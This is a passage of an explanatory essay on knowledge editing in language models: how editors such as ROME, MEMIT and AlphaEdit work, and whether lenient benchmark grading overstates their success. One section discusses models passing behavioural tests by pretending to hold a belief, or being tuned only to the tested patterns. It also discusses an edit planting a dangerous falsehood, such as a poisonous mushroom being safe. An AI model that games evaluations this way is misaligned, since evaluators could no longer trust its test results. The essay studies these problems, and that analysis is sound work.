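# Can behavioural benchmarks show that a knowledge edit changed what a language model believes?

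## How a fact is edited into a language model and how the edit is scored

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing a language model's answer to one factual question, or to a chosen list of them, without retraining the model from scratch. A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that hold whatever the model has learned about the world. Some of what it has learned is wrong, and some becomes outdated. Retraining is slow and expensive, so over the past several years researchers have built editors, which are algorithms that make small, targeted changes so that the model gives a new answer.

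Whether such a change alters what the model believes is a separate and contested question. Published success rates for editors often exceed 90%, but Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn’t Learn*, reported that edited models often generate the new answer and then fail to choose it when given both the new and old answers. Judging that claim, or the replies to it, requires knowing what an editor does to the network and what those success rates count as a success.

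One example from their paper is the asteroid 14 Irene, which the British astronomer John Russell Hind discovered in 1851. Asked who discovered it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (an open model from Meta with eight billion weights) answers "Aubert". When prompted to recall some background, the model produced a passage about a radioactive isotope with a half-life of 2.1 million years instead of the asteroid. The unedited model's answer, "Aubert", is the original answer, and "John Russell Hind", which the edit is meant to install, is the target answer. The dataset also includes a false alternative, the German astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding, which is useful for experiments that edit the same fact more than once.

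Formally, an edit is a pair $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the question and $y$ is the target answer. The unedited model $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, returns "Aubert" for $x$. An editor must find new weights $\theta' = \theta + \Delta\theta$ such that $f_{\theta'}$ returns "John Russell Hind" for $x$. This definition constrains only the answer to $x$, not what the model outputs about asteroids or the year 1851.

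### Families of editors

The most obvious way to install an answer is finetuning, which means continuing to train the model on the question and its target answer until it produces that answer. The same weights are used for many other facts, which this training can disrupt, so practitioners restrict finetuning to one layer or cap how far any weight may move. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead uses much more text. A language model writes many documents that presuppose the new fact, such as encyclopedia entries and lecture notes that treat Hind's discovery of 14 Irene as common knowledge, and the model being edited trains on them as it would on ordinary text.

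A second family of methods trains an auxiliary network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the edit. The hypernetwork takes the gradient that finetuning would follow (the direction in which each weight should move to make the target answer more probable) and converts it into a weight update that does less damage to the model's other behaviour. The full gradient for one weight matrix is far too large to use as input, but for a single token it is the outer product of two vectors, so the hypernetwork only has to transform those vectors.

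Locate-then-edit methods find the part of the network that recalls a fact and change the weights there directly.

One can also leave the weights unchanged and put the fact in the prompt, for example by writing "John Russell Hind discovered 14 Irene" before the question. This often works, but the new answer lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) leave prompt-based editing out of their tests but grant that it may well do better at question answering. Related methods attach a memory module to the model and route the relevant questions to it. Gu and colleagues exclude these because they leave the original weights, which hold the old answer, unchanged.

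### Locate-then-edit, step by step

Most current language models are transformers, which keep one vector per token, called the hidden state, and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the hidden state, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, adds an output computed separately for each token. To compute this output, a first matrix and a nonlinear function turn the hidden state into a long vector $k$, and a second matrix $W$ turns $k$ into $Wk$. One can read $W$ as a lookup table that stores the value $Wk$ under the key $k$.

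Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested where in this stack a model looks up a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on each factual prompt under three conditions. In the first they ran the model normally and recorded every hidden state. In the second they added noise to the tokens naming the subject, which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its clean value, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, above the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs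 at most 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

Their editor, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), is based on that conclusion. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that ROME edits a layer fixed in advance from averaged tracing results, by default layer 6 in the model GPT-J. The "locate" in the family's name is therefore slightly misleading, since the method does not trace each new fact.

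The editor first computes the key for 14 Irene by running the model on text ending in "14 Irene" and recording the vector $k$ that enters $W$ at the last token of the name. Because $k$ varies somewhat with the preceding text, ROME averages it over 50 short random openings.

The editor next finds the desired value $m$, a vector that would make the model answer "John Russell Hind" if the MLP block output it at that position. It searches by gradient descent with all weights frozen, repeatedly overwriting the block's output with a trial vector, checking how probable the target answer has become, and adjusting the vector. ROME adds a second term to this search, which penalizes any change in how the model continues the phrase "14 Irene is a". Meng and colleagues meant this term to protect the model's general representation of the subject. But 14 Irene is an asteroid, and if the unedited model continues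 the phrase with "radioactive isotope", the search favours a vector that preserves this error while making the model name an astronomer as the discoverer.

What remains is to change $W$ so that $k$ retrieves $m$, while other keys go on retrieving what they did before. Let the columns of $K_0$ be those other keys and $M_0 = WK_0$ their present values. The editor looks for the change $\Delta$ that solves

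$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta)k - m\|^2 \;+\; \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - M_0\|^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the edit is from its target, and the second measures how much it disturbs everything else. MEMIT, ROME's successor for large batches of edits, uses this version. ROME requires the edit to meet its target exactly, $(W+\Delta)k = m$, and minimizes only the disturbance. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between the two objectives.

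Nobody has a list of the keys a model already uses, because pretraining leaves no such record. MEMIT estimates them from ordinary text. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the method, the estimate for GPT-J rests on 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) writes the resulting matrix as $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^\top]$, where the average runs over keys from the sample and $\lambda$ sets how heavily old associations weigh against new ones. With $C_0$ standing in for $K_0K_0^\top$, the minimization has an exact solution:

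$$\Delta = (m - Wk)\,k^\top\,(C_0 + kk^\top)^{-1}.$$

The factor $m - Wk$ is the gap between what the key retrieves now and what it should retrieve. A little algebra shows how much of the gap the edit closes. Write $s = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$, which is large when ordinary text seldom produces keys resembling $k$. After the edit the key retrieves

$$(W+\Delta)k = Wk + \frac{s}{1+s}\,(m - Wk).$$

With $s = 4$, the edit covers 80% of the distance. A subject whose key is similar to many others gets a weaker edit, and raising $\lambda$ weakens every edit. The fraction of the distance covered therefore reflects the trade-off between installing the new fact and preserving the old ones.

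MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. According to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), it computes the desired change once, at the highest of these layers, then updates the layers from the bottom up. After updating each layer, it recomputes the keys and how much of the desired change remains, because editing a lower layer affects all the layers above it.

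### AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit

Three editors appear again and again in the dispute over belief. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, object to the trade-off itself. When an editor weighs new facts against old ones and favours the new, small disturbances add up over thousands of edits until the model forgets things and finally stops producing coherent text. Their remedy is to allow only those changes to $W$ that the old keys cannot register. The null space of $K_0$ consists of the changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K_0 = 0$, and adding any of them to $W$ leaves every old key with its old value. AlphaEdit computes $K_0K_0^\top$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, discards the directions that those facts use, and builds from the rest a matrix $P$ that projects any proposed change into the null space. The preservation term can then drop out of the objective:

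$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - M_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2 .$$

The columns of $K_1$ and $M_1$ are the keys and desired values of the current batch. The middle term keeps the change small, and the last term protects $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits. Protection of the sampled keys is exact in theory but approximate in practice, because almost no direction is completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free when its eigenvalue (roughly, how much the sampled keys use it) is below 0.01. Protection is not guaranteed for facts whose keys the Wikipedia sample missed.

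RLEdit, introduced in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trains a hypernetwork to edit a language model. Hypernetworks trained on one fixed model tend to fail after about 100 edits, because each edit changes the model slightly. RLEdit instead trains the hypernetwork over whole sequences of edits, treating it as a reinforcement learning agent whose actions are weight updates. The reward at each step is reduced by the model's loss on the current target answer, any drift in its predictions on unrelated questions, its loss on a window of recent edits (older ones count less), and the size of the update. The hypernetwork's own weights change only after a full sequence, so it learns to edit a model that has already been edited many times.

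UltraEdit needs no hypernetwork and no search for a subject. For each edit it runs the model forward and backward once and records two vectors at the position of the answer, the hidden state and the gradient. As Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, describe it, the hidden state indicates where in the network's space of representations the change belongs and the gradient indicates which way to move. The editor rescales both with a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, multiplies the rescaled gradient by the squared length of the rescaled hidden state, and solves a least-squares problem:

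$$\Delta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1} H^\top V .$$

The rows of $H$ are the hidden states, and the rows of $V$ are the scaled gradients. The formula is close to MEMIT's, but it has the identity matrix $I$ where MEMIT has its estimate of the old keys. Gu and colleagues argue that the running rescaling justifies this substitution. When they froze the running statistics used for rescaling during 20,000 edits, the share of successful edits fell from 84.5% to 1.1%.

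AlphaEdit's desired values, RLEdit's reward and UltraEdit's gradient all derive from the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of the target answer after the question. The standard scores measure something very similar.

### The three scores

Efficacy is the share of edited questions to which the model now gives the target answer. Generalization is the same share on paraphrases, such as "Whose discovery was 14 Irene?". Specificity concerns questions that have nothing to do with the edit, where the answers should stay as they were. With $P_{\theta'}$ for the edited model's probabilities, $x'$ for a paraphrase and $(x_u, y_u)$ for an unrelated question and its answer, the definitions are

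$$\text{Efficacy} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = \arg\max_{a} P_{\theta'}(a \mid x)\}\big],$$

$$\text{Generalization} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = \arg\max_{a} P_{\theta'}(a \mid x')\}\big],$$

$$\text{Specificity} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y_u = \arg\max_{a} P_{\theta'}(a \mid x_u)\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the test set.

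For specificity, Gu and colleagues define $y_u$ as the model's own original prediction. By that definition the unedited model would score 100%, but their table gives it 38.2% and RLEdit 49.2%. The score evidently measures agreement with the dataset's answers, many of which the unedited model never gave. An edited model can therefore score higher on specificity than the unedited one, which would be impossible if the score measured what stayed the same.

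These formulas are used with ZsRE (Zero-shot Relation Extraction), a question-answering dataset that editing research has adopted as a benchmark. Each record holds a question with its answer, a paraphrase and an unrelated question. The 14 Irene example comes from it. The unrelated questions can be about any topic, but an edit to 14 Irene is more likely to change a model's answers about other asteroids than about baseball records. Meng and colleagues found that these questions detect damage poorly. On GPT-2 XL, every editor they tried scored between 23% and 25% on specificity, as did the unedited model.

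They built CounterFact to catch that kind of spillover. It has 21,919 records, and every target answer in it is false, for instance that Pierre Curie's field was medicine. A false target matters because a model may already lean towards a true one, in which case the edit has little to do. Specificity in CounterFact uses neighbouring subjects for which the true answer really holds, such as other physicists. The scoring rule is different too. An edit counts as effective when the model gives the false target $o^*$ a higher probability than the true answer $o^c$:

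$$P_{\theta'}(o^* \mid x) > P_{\theta'}(o^c \mid x).$$

Generalization applies the same comparison to paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects the inequality must run the other way. This is a lenient test of efficacy, because an edit passes with the target at 2% and the true answer at 1%, even if the model would in fact write something else. Meng and colleagues also report the average size of the difference, which partly makes up for this. Their results for single edits to GPT-2 XL show why one score is not enough:

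| GPT-2 XL on CounterFact (Meng and colleagues) | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Finetuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a hypernetwork) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The four editors are indistinguishable on efficacy alone. Finetuning scores well but also gives the new answer for neighbouring subjects, while the capped version learns little beyond the one wording. All methods do worse after many edits. AlphaEdit uses a null-space projection meant to protect other facts, but after 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, Fang and colleagues report that its specificity had fallen from 89.5% to 67.9%, with efficacy at 98.9%.

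### Three ways to grade an answer

The formulas for ZsRE treat the model's most probable answer as a single item, but a real answer is a string of tokens. Evaluators have three main ways of obtaining the string and comparing it with the target.

The first is exact match with teacher forcing, a procedure borrowed from training. The evaluator feeds the model the question and the correct answer together, and reads off, in a single pass, which token the model would have predicted at each position of the answer. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, no prediction then depends on the model's own earlier ones. If the target is $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the prediction at position $t$ is

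$$a_t = \arg\max_{v} P_{\theta'}(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

and the score, in the form that Yang and colleagues describe as usual in editing research, is the fraction of positions at which $a_t = y_t$. Despite the name "exact match", this gives partial credit.

The second is exact match on free generation. The model writes its answer one token at a time, conditioning each token on those it has already produced, and the evaluator checks whether the answer matches the target exactly. The evaluator supplies no correct tokens during generation, so the test resembles how people question the model in practice.

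A small invented example shows the gap between the two. Suppose the tokenizer splits "John Russell Hind" into four tokens, and an edit has made the later ones easy to predict but left "Aubert" narrowly the most likely start. Teacher forcing then runs as follows.

| Position | What the model has in front of it | Its prediction | Target | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the question | Au | John | 0 |
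| 2 | the question, John | Russell | Russell | 1 |
| 3 | the question, John Russell | H | H | 1 |
| 4 | the question, John Russell H | ind | ind | 1 |

The score is 3/4. In free generation, the model produces "Au", then "bert", and stops. Its answer is "Aubert", as it was before the edit, so it scores 0. A thousand edits with this result would show an efficacy of 75%, even though none gave a correct answer in free generation. The one token the model gets wrong is the first, which matters most because it determines which name the model gives. Once the evaluator has supplied "John Russell H", predicting the rest tests little more than spelling.

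Much of the problem comes from partial credit. If the evaluator required all four teacher-forced predictions to be right, a model that always writes its most probable token would produce the same four tokens unaided, and the two procedures would agree on every edit up to the length of the target. Beyond that length they could still differ, since a freely generating model may carry on past the correct answer and spoil it. Yang and colleagues show an edited model that, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, gives Röntgen's full name and then repeats it over and over. Teacher forcing misses this error because it stops at the end of the target. Yang and colleagues also set out to measure how much these problems have inflated published results.

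Exact match on free generation also rejects correct answers, such as "J. R. Hind" and "The asteroid was discovered by John Russell Hind". The third grading method avoids this by giving the question, the target and the model's answer to a stronger language model, which marks the answer correct or incorrect. Gu and colleagues instruct their judge to accept reordered names but to reject an answer that leaves out part of the target, adds something false or repeats itself. The judge's verdicts vary with the wording of its instructions, and it is slow. In their own experiments, Gu and colleagues found that grading took 0.05 minutes with teacher forcing and 1.82 with free generation, and they estimated 651 minutes for a judge model taking the answers one after another. This difference in speed partly explains why teacher forcing became popular.

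Suppose an edit passes under the strictest of these three scores. The model writes "John Russell Hind" without being given the name, for every paraphrase in the test set, and the judge accepts each answer. The model might still describe 14 Irene as an isotope, pick "Aubert" from a list of two names, or carry some internal trace of the old answer that no question brings out. None of the three scores measures any of this. To judge whether the model now believes the new answer, we need to know which facts about the model would make that true.

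## The view that better behavioural tests are enough

On one view, a belief is only a pattern of behaviour. Saying that someone believes Hind discovered 14 Irene sums up many things that person does or would do, such as naming Hind when asked and correcting a friend who credits Aubert. Nothing else has to be true of the person, or of a model. If an edited model scores well on a benchmark and then describes 14 Irene as an isotope, on this view the benchmark sampled too little of its behaviour, and the evaluator should sample more.

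The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). One can predict a chess program's next move without reading its code by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, then working out what a good player would do. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and argued that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs, because having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way. His account allows for borderline cases, which are common in language models. If a model gives one answer in a quiz and another in an essay, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether it believes the first, only a description of when it acts as if it does.

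### Testing what follows from an edit

The standard scores don't measure the consequences of the new fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these ripple effects and built a benchmark, RippleEdits, to test for them.

One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. If the model has learned this, it should name Prince when asked for Carminowe's sibling, and include Carminowe's profession when asked for the professions of Prince's siblings. It should also name Carminowe as a sibling of "the founder of Paisley Park Records" and of "Prince Roger Nelson", since both phrases refer to Prince. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister and give the same answer as before when asked who his mother is.

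Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked on the edited question and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so failed edits and missing knowledge don't explain low scores. The editors they tried (ROME, MEMIT and the hypernetwork MEND) still averaged only 38% to 66%, depending on the model. When questions used another name for the same subject, the edited models got at least 86.8% right in every setting. They did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for famous subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on these consequences for randomly sampled subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Leaving the weights unchanged and writing "Imagine that" plus the new fact before the question worked better, beating ROME by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA.

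Cohen and colleagues concluded that editing methods mostly make surface-level changes, but their own error analysis complicates that conclusion. They read 200 wrong responses from LLaMA after ROME edits and found that only 20.5% repeated the original answer. Another 45% gave no answer, for instance by calling the matter unknown, and the rest gave some other wrong name or unrelated text. The original answer should have appeared far more often if the old belief had survived intact, so these models look more like systems with no settled view.

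*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of facts. If an edit changes the British Prime Minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty, although the edit mentioned neither woman. The benchmark's questions link two to four facts, and Zhong and colleagues used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact before the edit. They wrote each question in three ways and gave credit if the model answered any of the three correctly.

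| GPT-J (Zhong and colleagues) | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop, reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model knew every link but answered only 40.5% of the questions, so that is the fair baseline for the edited models. A fall to about 7% is still severe. Zhong and colleagues describe current editors as hard-coding facts into the weights instead of integrating them. But part of the failure is in combining facts, because ROME's score rises from 7.4% to 19.9% when the model writes out its intermediate steps.

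The unedited model may also never have combined any facts. It may have memorised that Carrie Johnson was the Prime Minister's wife as a separate fact, repeated many times in its training data. Editing the Prime Minister's name would not change that fact. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that unedited models answered some multi-hop questions correctly but got the underlying single fact wrong, and suspected this kind of memorisation. Some evaluations try to separate these possibilities. *PokeMQA* (2023) gives credit only when every intermediate answer is also right. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the edited link, the unedited link and the two-hop question separately, so readers can see which failed.

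Huang and colleagues raised a more basic problem with the older datasets: nobody had checked whether the model was wrong before the edit. Unedited Llama2-7B already answered 37.5% of the ZsRE questions correctly, and 61.4% of those in WikiBio, another popular dataset. Their benchmark, HalluEditBench, therefore starts from facts that each model gets wrong, about 2,000 per model across 26 topics, so the unedited model scores zero on the edited questions. FT-M, a finetuning editor that scores close to 100% on the older datasets, reached only about 60% on HalluEditBench for two of the three models.

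They then varied the behaviour they tested. Their questions include yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed forms, and chains of up to six facts. They also told the model up to ten times that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept that answer. No editor did well on every test. GRACE, which keeps edits in a lookup table outside the original weights, was the best of seven editors on the edited question. On differently worded questions about the same fact, models edited with GRACE did worse than they had before editing. GRACE also did poorly when the model was challenged, whereas ROME and MEMIT kept nearly the same scores from the first challenge to the tenth on two of the three models. On Dennett's view, this is how the method ought to work. A model edited with GRACE acts as if it believed the new fact in one narrow setting, and the wider tests show this without anyone inspecting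 its weights.

### Scoring the whole answer

Broader questions achieve little if the evaluator grades the answers leniently. Yang and colleagues measured how much the usual grading had overstated the editors' success. They collected 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets into a benchmark called QAEdit, and used six editors on three open models to correct answers that each model had got wrong. They graded every edit in two ways. The usual way presents the bare question, uses teacher forcing, cuts the output off at the length of the target answer, and gives credit for each matching token. The realistic way puts task instructions before the question, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and has a judge model decide whether the answer is correct.

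The editors averaged 95.6% on QAEdit under the usual grading and 38.9% under the realistic grading. The same change of grading lowered their average from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so new questions do not explain the drop on QAEdit.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the grading at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions.

| How the evaluator grades (Yang and colleagues) | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | GRACE | WISE |
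|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, credit per token | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| Free generation, cut at target length, credit per token | 96.7% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 76.5% |
| Free generation, cut at target length, judge model | 95.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 70.0% |
| Free generation to a natural stop, judge model | 47.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| The same, with task instructions first | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

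Teacher forcing is the best-known flaw in these tests, but removing it lowers ROME's score by less than two points in this series. The drop is larger when instructions precede the question, about eight points for ROME and twelve for MEMIT. Scores fall by far the most when the model is allowed to finish its answer. When asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, one edited model begins with the target, "Mary Kom", and continues with a sentence about her being the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics.

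An answer like that is no use to the person who asked, so the judge is right to fail it. But the failure is weaker evidence that the original belief survived, because the old answer has not come back. The model has learned to produce a name but not what to do next. The fall from 96% to 39% therefore shows how rarely an edit yields a usable answer, but overstates how often the original belief survived. GRACE's 0.0% in the last row is stronger evidence against a change in belief, because a few words of instruction before the question were enough to make the new answer disappear.

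Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to each model, one after another. Averaged over the editors, realistic accuracy on the edited questions was 12.4%, 8.9% and 6.5% on the three models. ROME and MEMIT never exceeded 0.2%, and even under lenient grading with teacher forcing, ROME reached at most 11.4%. FT-M did best, at 22.9% to 53.1%, but it also ruined most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. Even when Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make only 100 edits, in five batches, accuracy on the first batch dropped sharply as they added the later ones. They did not test AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit, which their designers built for long sequences of edits, so we can learn little from these figures about the editors at the centre of the present dispute.

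Papers that introduced new editors in 2026 have applied these lessons unevenly. *HiEdit* (2026) still reports the usual efficacy, generalization and specificity scores on ZsRE and CounterFact, but adds a measure of how well the earliest edits last. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines success by the same three properties under other names. By contrast, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that teacher forcing makes edits look more usable than they are, and adds tests using free generation, multiple-choice questions and multi-hop questions.

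In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, a judge model grades whole answers from 0 to 5 and gives the lower mark when in doubt. One answer that scored 0 opens with the new fact, then retracts it and returns to the old one, which an evaluator who read only the opening would have missed. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) uses a judge earlier, to establish what the unedited model knew, and tells it to grade answers by meaning instead of looking for a particular string.

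### When is an edited model wrong?

All these tests need an answer key. For Carminowe's sibling, the key is easy to write because being a sibling is symmetric. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that many edits have no such easy key, and that it is sometimes nearly impossible to say what else ought to change.

If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. It is unclear what probability the model should then give to Obama's being American. Philosophers have worked for decades on how to choose among such possibilities and have not agreed on a method. Much simpler edits raise the same problem. If the British Prime Minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places, and there is little reason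 to prefer one.

A rational agent's conclusions also depend on its prior beliefs. Suppose the model that treats 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope learns that John Russell Hind discovered it. The model might reasonably infer that 14 Irene is an asteroid, but only if it knows that Hind was an astronomer. If it believes Hind was a chemist, the rational response is to keep believing that 14 Irene is an isotope. Marking "isotope" as a failure of the edit therefore assumes a background belief about Hind that the model may not have. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked such background beliefs when judging an edited model.

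The false facts in many benchmarks make this worse. One edit in RippleEdits states that Bill Gates is married to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died centuries before he was born. It follows that her mother is his mother-in-law. It is unclear whether it also follows that Gates lived in early modern Italy, that she is alive today, or that two women share the name.

Hase and colleagues' proposal is to fix a standard of rational revision first and to test models against it afterwards. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about an invented world, in which some facts make others more likely. Where a person studied, for example, affects that person's probable occupation. Since they had written the rules of this world, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one who adjusts probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants, would conclude after any edit. For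 a person $s$, the probability of an occupation $o_d$ is a weighted average over the places $o_u$ where $s$ might have studied:

$$p(o_d \mid s) = \sum_{o_u} p(o_d \mid o_u)\; p(o_u \mid s).$$

The reasoner learns both factors by counting sentences in the corpus, and it treats an edit as new sentences that all state the same thing. Suppose that after an edit it assigns a 95% probability to Grace Stone Coates having studied at San Salvador University and 5% to her having studied at the school given before the edit. If 60% of San Salvador's graduates are politicians, against 10% from the other school, the probability that she is a politician should be $0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.575$. The percentages are invented, but the edit is from the paper. This calculation gives an explicit standard by which an edited model that still calls her a Hollywood producer is wrong, even though the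 edit never mentioned her job.

Hase and colleagues trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on this corpus and edited it with a form of finetuning. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer to the edited question 100% of the time but the right answer to the related question only 1% of the time. This is a clear example of an isolated edit, but it comes from one editing method and a very small model. The model was also incoherent before it was edited, since the probabilities it gave a sentence and its negation did not add up to one. The researchers allow that a larger model might do better.

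They also doubt whether a language model has beliefs of its own to revise. Because it learned from text by millions of people, it may work more like a simulator of many speakers than like one speaker. An edit might then change what the model writes in the voice of an encyclopedia but not what it writes in other voices. Dennett's view can accommodate this by ascribing beliefs to the model only in a given role, but "the model believes it" then becomes shorthand for a claim about many roles, each of which needs testing.

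Researchers can still test by behaviour, but they must restrict the answer key to consequences that follow with certainty, or to artificial worlds in which someone has worked out the probabilities. One missed consequence also proves little. People who heard that Sunak had become Prime Minister did not stop to update every belief that depended on it, and Hase and colleagues point out that an agent that tried to trace every consequence of every new fact would never do anything else.

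### Passing the tests without the belief

The main objection to the behavioural view is that every list of tests is finite, so a model could learn only the tested patterns. This is a real risk in knowledge editing, because developers choose between editors by their benchmark scores. The risk is greater with RLEdit, because its training reward closely resembles the efficacy and specificity metrics.

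A model can pass behavioural tests for a belief by pretending to hold it. An evaluator testing whether a model believes that Neptune is the largest planet could offer Neptune in a multiple-choice question that leaves out Jupiter, then in one that includes it. She could also ask for a short essay on the planets, or ask the model to weigh the case for each and decide. A capable chat model told to pretend that Neptune is the largest can pass all of these tests, and hardly anyone would say that its belief had changed.

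A defender can reply that nobody tells an edited model to pretend, and that plain questions normally bring out what a model takes to be true. That is reasonable for an unedited model but less so for an edited one, since the edit may itself have taught the model to play along with a single claim. One way to test for this is to find a case where playing along would conflict with something else the model has learned, such as avoiding harm. For example, if an edit has taught a model that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, a tester can check whether it reassures a user who is about to cook one. Reassurance would suggest more than pretence, though models do sometimes keep pretending even when it could cause harm. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because a model that sincerely believed the mushroom was safe might still refuse out of general caution about wild mushrooms.

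The better reply is to hold back whole kinds of behaviour, not just individual questions. If developers tune an editor on paraphrases and two-hop questions, the evaluator can test it with reversed questions and hostile follow-ups. Other researchers use negated statements, or estimation problems and practical tasks that rely on the fact without asking for it. We would not expect a model that had learned only the patterns used in tuning to do well on a kind of test its editor's developers never saw.

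*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this by generating six kinds of question from a graph of related facts. Some test for remnants of the old fact, and some set the new answer against alternatives. Luo and colleagues report that editing improved accuracy within the edited domain but made models less stable on adversarial questions and on material outside it. The generated questions are all multiple choice, with four options each, but the researchers also asked the models open-ended questions and used the answers to identify six main ways updates fail.

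Withholding some kinds of behaviour from developers works only until the evaluators publish them. Developers can then tune for those too, and someone has to devise new ones. Defenders of the behavioural view can accept this, since people also judge each other's beliefs from a finite sample of behaviour. The view does not favour free generation over other formats, so Gu and colleagues' choice test is a behavioural test like the rest. If an edited model writes "John Russell Hind" and then picks "Aubert" from a list of two, the choice is, on this view, evidence against the model believing what it wrote.

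## The view that high scores hide surface compliance

On the behavioural view, a wrong choice is one piece of evidence to weigh against the answer the model wrote. Gu and colleagues give the choice much more weight. They argue that free generation shows only "what the model can be nudged to say", while the choice shows whether the edit replaced the old memory.

Gu and colleagues argue that an edited model can pass an ordinary question by rote because the question never mentions the old answer. The edit only has to make "John" the most likely token after "Who discovered 14 Irene?", so the model can pass without comparing Hind with Aubert. A multiple-choice question names both men and makes the model choose between them. In their Superman example, the model places him in the "New Gods" universe before the edit. After the edit, it correctly answers "DC Universe" to an ordinary question but goes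 back to "New Gods" when the prompt lists both options.

Gu and colleagues took much of their design from a study of unedited models. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined what a model does when a passage in its prompt contradicts the answer it would give unaided. Three of the five people who wrote that study also worked on the 2026 paper. Xie, Zhang and colleagues asked each model to choose between its own answer, a contrary answer and "Uncertain", because a freely written reply can contain both answers, so a grader can't tell which one the model chose. Gu and colleagues kept this format but used it to draw a much stronger conclusion, about whether an edit has overwritten what the weights store.

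### How the choice test works

The choice test is called the Self-Assessment Multiple Choice Question, or SA-MCQ. Its prompt starts with an instruction to pick the option that best answers the question, using the information given and the model's own knowledge. A slot for background information follows, which contains only "(none)" in the basic version. The question comes after that, with the original answer as option A and the target answer as option B. The model must reply with a single letter. For 14 Irene, A is "Aubert" and B is "John Russell Hind".

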